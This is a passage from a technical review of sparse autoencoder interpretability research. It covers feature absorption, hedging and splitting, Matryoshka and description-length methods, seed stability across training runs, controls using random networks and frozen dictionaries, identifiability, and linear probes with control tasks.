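Suppose there is only one latent for the same three activations, ignoring bias terms. A latent at (1, 0) tracks the parent and leaves out the child. Its squared error is 1 on the 10% of tokens where both are present, or 0.1 on average. Tilting the latent to about (0.96, 0.29) reduces the average to 0.07, because the improvement on those tokens outweighs a small loss on tokens with the parent alone. The best single latent is therefore mostly "starts with S" with some "short" mixed in, which the paper calls hedging.

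In this example, the reconstruction term causes the tilt. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the tilted latent is active on exactly the same tokens as the clean one. Hedging can also affect features that aren't parent and child. If two features tend to occur together, a narrow dictionary may blend them, although a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent this. If they are negatively correlated, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other.

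To look for hedging in real dictionaries, the researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, added 64 new latents, and continued training. An old latent that had contained part of a feature should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. They measured how far the old latents moved along the new directions, compared with random directions, and used a copy without the new latents as a control. Hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the widest they tested. In one case, a new latent responded to stylesheet links in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", the HTML attribute used in such links.

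But a blended latent isn't necessarily wrong. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can itself merge features that usually occur together, and a dictionary that blends them would then describe the network correctly. The measurements on Gemma show that latents change when a dictionary gets wider, but not which version matches the model more closely.

Setting L0 involves a similar choice. Shi and colleagues describe later work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), who found mixed latents when L0 was either too low or too high, and concluded that it is too low in many commonly used dictionaries.

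### Splitting and compound latents

As a dictionary grows, several more specific latents often replace a single one. This is called splitting. In an example from Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger dictionary had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Some splitting is harmless. In one Gemma Scope dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens starting with "l" and with "L", and anyone interested in the letter can easily use both. It is harder to tell whether a split reflects a distinction the model makes. Shi and colleagues report that Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated data from two clusters of points and found that a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a better combination of error and sparsity than the best dictionary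 of two. So the objective can reward splitting even when the data contains no more clusters to find.

The demand for sparsity can also favour latents that combine features the model keeps separate. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can describe any coloured shape with six latents, two of them active at a time, or with nine latents, one for each combination and only one active at a time. Sparsity favours the nine, so a large dictionary may contain a latent for "blue square" but none for "blue" or "square", even though the model treats colour and shape independently.

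Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used this example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* to question whether a large enough SAE dictionary would find the model's canonical units, a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. Many researchers had hoped it would.

Researchers tested whether SAE dictionaries were complete by stitching them together, adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. If the error falls, the added latent supplies something the smaller dictionary lacked, whereas a rise means it duplicates information already there. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by how closely each matched anything in the smaller dictionary. In a comparison of dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the larger one had no close match, including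 one for the phrase "make sure". Adding unmatched latents generally reduced the error at each of the four increases in size they followed step by step.

The remaining latents mostly represented information that the smaller dictionary already captured, but with fewer latents active. Some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both a "blue" latent and a "square" latent.

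To find out whether latents could be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE instead of on a model's activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini saw only the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

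Absorption would put the capital E in the Einstein latent. If the "starts with E" latent stays off for "Einstein", the Einstein latent has to supply the "starts with E" direction.

Stitching gives good evidence that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. The evidence from the meta-SAE is weaker, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions and the researchers did not test whether the model uses the parts separately. The meta-SAE also limits how many of its own latents can be active, so its parts may be compounds too. Still, the two results together make it hard to treat any one dictionary size as the right one. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. That is sensible advice for building a detector, but it doesn't help with finding out how many features the model has. Dictionaries of the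 same size can also differ from one training run to another.

### One curve, many latents

Sparsity also affects how a dictionary represents features that vary along a curve. Suppose a model uses two numbers to place the twelve months evenly around a circle of radius one. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down can rebuild every month exactly, with one or two latents active per month and an average total activity of 1.24. Twelve latents, one per month, can also do this, with one active latent and a total activity of 1. The penalty therefore favours the twelve latents, but a list of them doesn't show that the months form a circle or that December is next to January.

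*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic, October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters to decide where to break a line of text. As Shi and colleagues summarise it, the model represents the count along a low-dimensional curve and computes with that curve, while the dictionary divides the curve into many pieces. Each latent covers a stretch of the curve, so it responds to a range of counts.

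In Olah's terms, a list of latents for different counts can be faithful without being simple, and it may be enough to show whether the model keeps count. But if the model computes by moving or comparing positions on a curve, the list leaves out the relationship that makes the computation possible. Someone reading each latent separately might conclude that the model had memorised many unrelated cases.

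More latents don't reliably fix this. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which Bhalla and colleagues (2026) applied five SAE designs to Llama 3.1 8B and looked for a small group of latents that would jointly span each curve. But explained variance kept rising as they allowed more latents, well past the number of dimensions the curve occupied.

It also isn't always clear that a curve is a unit the model itself uses. GPT-2 small has neat circles for days and months but answers very few questions about them correctly, and Shi and colleagues cite work showing that twelve correlated one-dimensional features can produce a similar circle when compressed. The line-breaking study is more convincing because it examined how the model uses the curve.

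### What each encoder assumes

The encoder adds further assumptions about shape, which differ between SAE designs. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked them out in *Projecting Assumptions*.

A latent in a ReLU SAE switches on when a weighted sum of the activation's entries passes a threshold, so it is on everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the mild and extreme versions of a property lie in the same direction, at strengths 1 and 3, and its absence is strength 0. Any latent that is on for the mild version must also be on for either the extreme version or the absence, so no single latent can be on only for the mild version. JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope, have the same limitation.

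A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents for each input, which allows more flexible boundaries. But it assumes that concepts differ in angle and that each needs the same number of latents. A concept that varies in thirty independent ways gets no more latents than one that varies in six.

Hindupur and colleagues tested both predictions on artificial clusters. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with perfect F1 scores for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate from the others, but their scores stayed below about 0.5 for a cluster that no flat boundary could separate. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions each. The TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it had more active latents than the cluster had dimensions.

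They then designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an activation is to a learned point. It scored 1.0 on both kinds of cluster. It also had the most specific latents in tests on small transformers trained on an artificial grammar and on DINOv2, an image model. But SpaDE is built on the assumption that distance separates concepts, and at high sparsity it can break a concept into special cases. The tests covered only mutually exclusive concepts, such as parts of speech or classes of image. Features in a large language model routinely overlap, so SpaDE's results may not carry over to them.

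### Nested dictionaries

Absorption happens because a general latent can stay off without raising the error, as long as a specific one makes up the difference. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, removed this option for part of the dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each made of the first m latents of the whole. Training adds up their errors:

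loss = sum of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² over the chosen sizes m

where x̂ₘ is the rebuilt activation using only the first m latents. The small dictionaries have to work without help from the later latents, so the early latents tend to be general.

This works in the parent and child example because absorption increases the smallest dictionary's error. Suppose that dictionary contains only latent 1. In the faithful version, it misses the child on 10% of tokens, for an average error of 0.1. In the absorbed version, latent 1 is off on those tokens, so the dictionary misses both features and its error is 0.2. Absorption therefore no longer lowers the total loss unless the sparsity penalty is very strong.

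On artificial data with a known hierarchy, Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features, while a standard SAE absorbed them. They also found that, for a small model trained on children's stories, a standard dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which now had its own. In Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard ones at the same L0, but slightly higher reconstruction error. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs also did well on a wider set of benchmarks, and that their performance held steady or improved as the dictionary grew.

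The drawback is that small inner dictionaries hedge because they are narrow. In the example, the inner dictionary has an error of 0.1 with the faithful latent 1, but only 0.07 with the tilted one from earlier. Chanin and colleagues therefore see Matryoshka SAEs as exchanging absorption for hedging. Because absorption subtracts some of the child from the parent's encoder and hedging adds some, they tried to balance the two effects by giving the inner dictionaries less weight.

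In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers multiplied the weight by about 0.75 at each step inwards and trained ten SAEs for each setting. The SAEs with these reduced weights did better than both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on three measures, including splitting, and still scored well on absorption. One measure of how well the latents could remove an unwanted association improved with heavier inner weights instead, and the researchers could not explain why. They also showed that one set of weights can't always balance every parent and child.

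These results count against the view that absorption is unavoidable with SAEs. They don't settle whether the nested dictionary describes the model more accurately. Shi and colleagues observe that nesting builds a hierarchy into the tool in advance, so finding one afterwards doesn't establish that the model uses it.

### Counting bits instead of latents

Another approach is to replace sparsity with a better measure of simplicity. L0 takes no account of how many latents there were to choose from. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) measure the number of bits needed to send a description to someone who already has the dictionary. Each active latent requires some bits for its strength and some to identify it:

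bits per token ≈ L0 × (bits for the strength + log₂ of the dictionary size)

For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits for each strength, the description takes 1,405 bits. Sending the original 768 numbers at 8 bits each would take 6,144. At the other extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token passage would have an L0 of 1, the sparsest possible, but would need about 2,000 bits just to identify the latent. (The researchers give 13,993, because they multiply by the 7 bits instead of adding them.) The comparison slightly favors the SAE, which loses 7% of the variance while the other two lose nothing, but it still shows why the sparsest description need not be the simplest.

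Among SAEs with the same error on images of handwritten digits, the one with the shortest description had latents for long strokes that appear in several digits. Sparser dictionaries had latents that looked like whole digits from the training data, and denser ones had latents for small fragments. Minimizing description length also discourages latents for compounds such as "blue square", unless the two features occur together often enough to justify the extra latent.

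Choosing the shortest description does not automatically prevent absorption. In the parent and child example, if we ignore strengths and encode only whether each latent is on, treating each latent separately, the shortest average code is 1.44 bits per token for the faithful pair and 1.35 for the absorbed pair. For such cases, the researchers suggest building the hierarchy into the code and sending the child's value only when the parent is on, which reduces the faithful pair to 1.30 bits. This repair, like the Matryoshka SAE, depends on giving the tool a hierarchy. The shortest description of the activations could also differ from the way the model uses them.

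### What an optimal dictionary looks like

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that better training methods would not remove absorption under the standard objective. He studies an idealised SAE that always finds the best latent activities for its dictionary, and derives conditions that any optimal solution must meet. One condition is that no latent can be on only when some other latent is on.

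Faithful latents for a parent feature and its child, such as "dog" and "labrador", break this rule because "labrador" is on only when "dog" is. An optimal dictionary can make the latents mutually exclusive by splitting "dog" into separate breeds, or by keeping a "dog" latent that stays off for labradors. If the dictionary has a "dog" latent but none for labradors, a related condition forces some of the labrador direction into "dog", which is another case of hedging.

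Dorrell checked an existing SAE for GPT-2 small on the kind of web text used to train it. None of the roughly 14 million pairings of 3,700 frequently active latents broke the rule. A lack of parent and child latents is no evidence that the model lacks hierarchies, because an optimal dictionary would have no such latents either way.

The rule did fail when he applied the same SAE to other text, such as French and German Wikipedia or computer code. On French text, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was active on every token where a certain grammatical latent was active. Researchers could use violations like these to detect when a dictionary doesn't fit their text. However, the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, and they apply to the standard penalty on total activity. The idealised SAE also leaves out the encoder restrictions that Hindupur and colleagues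 studied.

In theory, splitting can continue until each activation has its own latent. An activation of (1, 1) incurs a sparsity penalty of 2 if two latents at right angles share it, but only 1.41 if a single latent points straight at it. With enough latents, giving each activation its own never raises the penalty. Activations can share a latent without a higher penalty only if they lie in the same direction from the dictionary's starting point, the bias. Real dictionaries are far from this limit. The largest one trained by Leask and colleagues had 98,304 latents and 300 million training tokens. But making a dictionary wider to recover missing features moves it closer to the limit.

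## Do the features come from the model or from the method?

Most latents can't be checked against a known answer, such as the first letter of a word, so researchers use controls instead. They change something that shouldn't affect the result, such as the random numbers at the start of training, and check whether the latents stay the same. They also remove something that should matter, such as the model's own training, and check whether the dictionary gets worse. SAEs have done badly on both checks, raising the suspicion that their features are artifacts of the method.

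### Changing only the seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE starts training. If a dictionary simply listed the model's features, the seed would make little difference. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed.

Latents come in no particular order, so latent 12 in one dictionary might correspond to latent 30,000 in another. To match them, the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every latent exactly one partner in the other dictionary and makes the average cosine similarity as high as possible. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. This allows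 an angle of up to about 45 degrees, which is still much closer than two random directions would usually be. In the 768 dimensions of a small model's activations, random directions are nearly always within 10 degrees of a right angle.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each on one MLP of Pythia-160M, and the two shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. After Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

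Latents that recurred in every run had clearer meanings on average and tended to be active most often, though there were many exceptions to the pattern in activity. Some latents without a match were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its assigned partner in the second dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

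Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. Absorption is probably not the main cause of the incomplete overlap, since it gets worse with longer training and fewer active latents, both of which increased the overlap.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations, not a universal list of the features a model uses. Their results are evidence against any single dictionary being complete, but weaker evidence that the unmatched latents are false. If a model has far more features than a dictionary has latents, two dictionaries could contain only real features and still differ, because each run learned some that the other missed. The lower overlap in larger dictionaries doesn't rule this out, because the extra latents go to rarer features, where two runs are least likely to overlap.

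### How much comes back

Other researchers report higher agreement, partly because they measure it differently. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field should make consistency between runs a priority, and they report a score of 0.80 for TopK SAEs. Their score is an average over matched latents, so it can be high even when many individual latents fall below a cut-off. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose count, which requires only one good decoder match, and Paulo and Belrose's strict count.

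The largest study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, it counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them, but few latents were close to that average. About 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

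The type of SAE made a large difference:

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Among these three, the more accurate dictionaries were less repeatable. More training helped at first, but about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

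*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports similar shares for Pythia-70M. With three seeds, 64% of latents were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% when 128 could, and 3% when 256 could. The last setting is hardly sparse, since the activations have only 512 entries. In that setting, nearly four-fifths of the dictionary's latents were also almost never active.

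Lim and colleagues also checked whether matching latents respond to the same text, since matching directions don't guarantee this. In the two sparser settings, the activity of a stable latent and its match had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match. So a large part of each dictionary recurs across runs, and they could predict fairly well from a single run which latents would recur. The best single sign was that a latent's direction had close neighbours in its own dictionary. This surprised them because they had expected isolated directions to recur.

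### What the unstable latents are

Unstable latents seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of latents and measured how much the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions worsened. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents are active less often and more weakly. Removing the stable ones still did far more damage. Unstable latents also tended to respond to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically written explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents.

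Although individual directions changed from run to run, together they covered much the same space, so they aren't random noise. The three arrows A, B and C from the earlier example show how this can happen. Suppose activations are spread evenly over the plane. A dictionary with latents along A, B and C can rebuild every point, and so can one with all three arrows turned by 60 degrees. Each turned arrow lies halfway between two of the originals, at a cosine of 0.5 to each, so with a cut-off of 0.7 the dictionaries share no latents, even though both cover the same plane.

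To see whether real features could produce the same effect, the team built artificial activations from 100 features with known directions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true features poorly. An unstable latent can therefore be a poor description of a real feature.

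It is less clear whether this explains most of the instability in GPT-2. The unstable latents covered a space with an effective size of about 60% of the full number of dimensions, compared with 80% for stable latents. That leaves hundreds of dimensions, a much looser constraint than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues present the mechanism as one cause and don't claim that it accounts for every unstable latent.

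Stability has limits as evidence too. A latent that appears with every seed can't be an accident of the starting weights, but it may come from a bias that every run shares. In the parent and child example, the absorbed dictionary has the lower penalty whatever the seed, so repeated training should keep producing it. Similarly, if the customs data contains thousands of test labels from Dubois, every run will tend to create a latent for them.

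### Scoring explanations automatically

There are too many latents, often tens of thousands, for people to interpret by hand, so researchers usually have a language model do it. They give the model passages in which a latent was active, and it writes a short explanation, such as "words for measurements". A model then uses the explanation to predict when the latent will be active on new text. If the predictions are accurate, the latent gets a high automated interpretability score.

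The prediction task has several versions. In detection, the model picks out the passages that contain an activating token. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens activated the latent. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect predictions give 1.

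A low score is hard to interpret because the fault may lie with the latent or with its description, so *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, from the research group EleutherAI, proposes tests that don't use a description. A high score shows that the latent follows a pattern a short phrase can describe, but not that the model learned the pattern or uses it.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

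Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, showed how large that gap can be by training SAEs on networks that had learned little or nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared the trained versions with four alternatives:

- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
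- the same, except that the embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token, kept their trained values
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looked different every time

On Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The SAEs' reconstruction quality didn't clearly separate trained from randomised models either. The interpretability scores separated them better in smaller models. Randomised versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference for a one-layer model.

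What did separate the models was how many different tokens each latent responded to. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of the latent's activity that falls on one token, and the sum runs over all tokens. A latent that responds only to "short" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3, using logarithms to base 2. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models it stayed low, because most latents followed one token or a few.

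Those simple latents may be perfectly accurate. A network with random weights still gives the same token the same starting vector each time, so its activations contain information about the text. Some of the text's sparse structure survives as well. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where D holds the directions and z their strengths, multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

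Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few strengths still describe the result. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers with ReLUs can make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

A latent for the word "short" in a random network is therefore a reasonable description of that network, but its high score isn't evidence that the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim SAEs find only latents like this in trained models, and their entropy results suggest that SAEs find more.

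Repeatability also separates trained models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, although the explanations could still score highly. The loss is a little puzzling, because each token's vector was just as fixed as in the trained model. One possible reason is that different runs covered different tokens, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these dictionaries had only 16,384 latents.

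### Dictionaries that learned little

Another control leaves the language model unchanged and restricts the dictionary. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested ordinary SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation had 100 entries and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and used about 20 at a time, matching the data.

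When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance. But JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, while the plain TopK SAE recovered 43%. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features.

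This test is unusually hard in one respect, though, so the 7 to 9% is not an estimate for real models. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 active features add interference of roughly √20 × 0.1, or 0.45, to the reading of every other feature. With 3,200 features, about 40 absent ones would then have readings at least as high as that of a feature present at strength 1. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, even 100 active random features would add less than half as much interference. Real features are correlated, however, and Korznikov and colleagues expect this to make recovery harder.

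They then trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted versions. The first had a frozen decoder, so its latents' directions kept their random starting values. The second had a frozen encoder, which fixed at random what each latent responded to, apart from its threshold. The third had a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

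For probing, the researchers picked the one latent that best separated two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and measured how well it classified new text. For editing, they copied latent values from one word to another, say from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan while leaving its other answers about Paris alone. BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents gave these results:

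| | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automated interpretability, the best restricted version scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAE 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline comes close on all of them. The fully frozen baselines explain much less variance than trained SAEs do. In 30 comparisons across two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better at explaining variance in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Still, many of the gaps on probing and editing are uncomfortably small for measures that are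 supposed to show whether an SAE found the model's features.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that starting direction. In 2,304 dimensions, this is about thirty times the overlap expected by chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such latents have practically no chance of aligning closely with a given feature, but partial alignment may be enough for an edit to work. When they raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so partial alignment is unlikely to fully explain the score.

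The frozen decoders were still paired with freely trained encoders. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. A latent can detect a real concept even if its decoder direction is meaningless. Freezing the encoder is the stricter test of detection, and only about 30% of latents in that test scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

An ordinary JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.82 after a tenth of its training, close to its final 0.86, while most of its decoder directions were still near their random starting points. If much of the error falls before the directions have moved far, it makes sense that different seeds give different dictionaries and that longer training makes those dictionaries more similar.

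### The dead salmon

Among 73,728 latents, some will separate two classes of text by luck. Neuroscientists met the same problem in 2009, when a team put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard methods of the time, the team found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. They had tested many small volumes of brain without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a thousand tests on noise will produce about 50 false alarms.

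*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to explanations of neural networks. It treats an explanation as a statistical estimate, which a method infers from a limited sample of the network's activity and which can therefore be wrong. Researchers should report how uncertain the estimate is and compare it with a null model, a network that lacks whatever the explanation claims to have found. To test a score, they could randomise the network B times, apply the same method each time, and calculate

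p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

The null model determines what a difference means. If a trained network beats one whose weights are all random, the result depends on training in some way. If it also beats a network that keeps the trained embeddings, the result depends on something beyond those embeddings. A partly trained network could show when in training the property appeared. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) takes a related approach for individual latents. It uses a statistical method called knockoffs to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the latents a test accepts.

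The paper's own example uses BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Several components of its activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive, at the usual significance threshold and without correction for multiple tests. That correction would probably remove these correlations, but it wouldn't remove Heap and colleagues' result, because their random networks do contain information about the text, whereas a dead salmon has no information about the photographs. An effect can be far too large to be due to chance and still have nothing to do with training, and only a comparison with a random network would reveal this.

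*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also distinguishes four kinds of error that need different remedies. An estimate may vary from run to run, in which case more data or more runs will help. The type of explanation may fit the network badly. The measurement may not test the claim, as when a high interpretability score is offered as proof of learning. Finally, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, in which case all of them could beat the null model.

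### When more than one dictionary fits

Statisticians call a problem identifiable if ideal data would determine a single answer, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the latents. Finding features from activations isn't identifiable in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A network might store "thunder" and "lightning" along different directions, but if both were always active at equal strength, the activations would show only their sum.

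Even with a fixed dictionary, an activation may have several descriptions. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains a classical condition for uniqueness based on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them cancels to zero. If the spark is more than 2m, no activation has two different descriptions that each use at most m latents. The arrows A, B and C have a spark of 3, because all three cancel while no two do, so descriptions with one latent are unique. If strengths can be negative, descriptions with two latents need not be unique, because A and B at strength 1 give the same activation as C at strength −1.

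Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and latent activities, apart from order and sign. They prove that runs can agree on the dictionary and still differ in their latent activities. For example, two runs might both learn latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square", with the third direction equal to the other two combined. One encoder can describe a blue square with the first two latents and the other with the third. The dictionaries and reconstructions are identical, but anyone reading the active latents would get a different account from each run.

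They made three changes to a TopK SAE. The first lets latents take negative values, so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. The second penalises strong overlap between the directions of latents that are likely to be active together. The third replaces the encoder's single step with five, each correcting the last. They prove that two SAEs must nearly agree if both have low enough error and little of this overlap, and the data is varied enough.

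On artificial data with random features, the changes worked extremely well. The researchers divided the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in either. This overlap rose from 0.11 for the ordinary SAE to 0.997 with all three changes. Real activations were another matter:

| | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.63 | 0.52 |
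| Plus the overlap penalty | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Plus the five-step encoder | 0.38 | 0.36 |

An overlap of 0.40 means about 23 of the 40 latents active on a token are the same in both runs, and an overlap of 0.63 means about 31 are. The version that was nearly perfect on artificial data was the least repeatable here, although it had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues think training fails to find the best solution, so different runs still reach different solutions. Another possibility is that real activations, unlike the artificial data, aren't built from a fixed list of directions.

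Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, noticed that some latents in ordinary SAEs have almost unrelated encoder and decoder directions. Forcing the inner product of the two directions to equal one for every latent made dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B more similar across seeds and left almost no latents permanently inactive. Archetypal SAEs, an earlier design that ties latents to the range of real activations, had appeared very stable, but Brzozowski and Chung attribute this to the runs having started from the same initial values. A test of repeatability has to vary whatever might be producing the agreement. The Gemma Scope dictionaries have a similar problem because, according to Paulo and Belrose, the developers used a single seed for all of them.

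Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained far fewer unstable latents. This is a sensible way to get a reproducible dictionary, but it would be a risky way to decide which features are real. In their artificial data, keeping only the latents that recur in nearly every run would discard most descriptions of the 20 real features in the shared plane.

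## Does a probe show what the model uses, or only what can be read from it?

A probe avoids some of these difficulties because it is tested on labelled examples, where the correct answers are known. But it can be accurate even if the model does not use the property the probe predicts, and this is hard to rule out.

### Readable and used

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

score = w · x + b

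where x is the activation and w holds one weight per entry. The dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding the results. A positive score means "yes", and training chooses w and b to fit the labelled examples. If the property has more than two values, the probe has a separate w and b for each value and picks the one with the highest score. Since w is itself a direction, researchers can also remove it from an activation or add more of it.

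Suppose the customs network has a distinct activation for every city, and someone trains a probe to predict whether the city is on a river. The probe may do very well on those cities, although rivers have nothing to do with customs forms. It learned about rivers from the labels, and the activation only identified the city. Even when a network does compute a property, later layers may not use it. Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing.

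### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn from its training labels alone. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A probe can learn random tags only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

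| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

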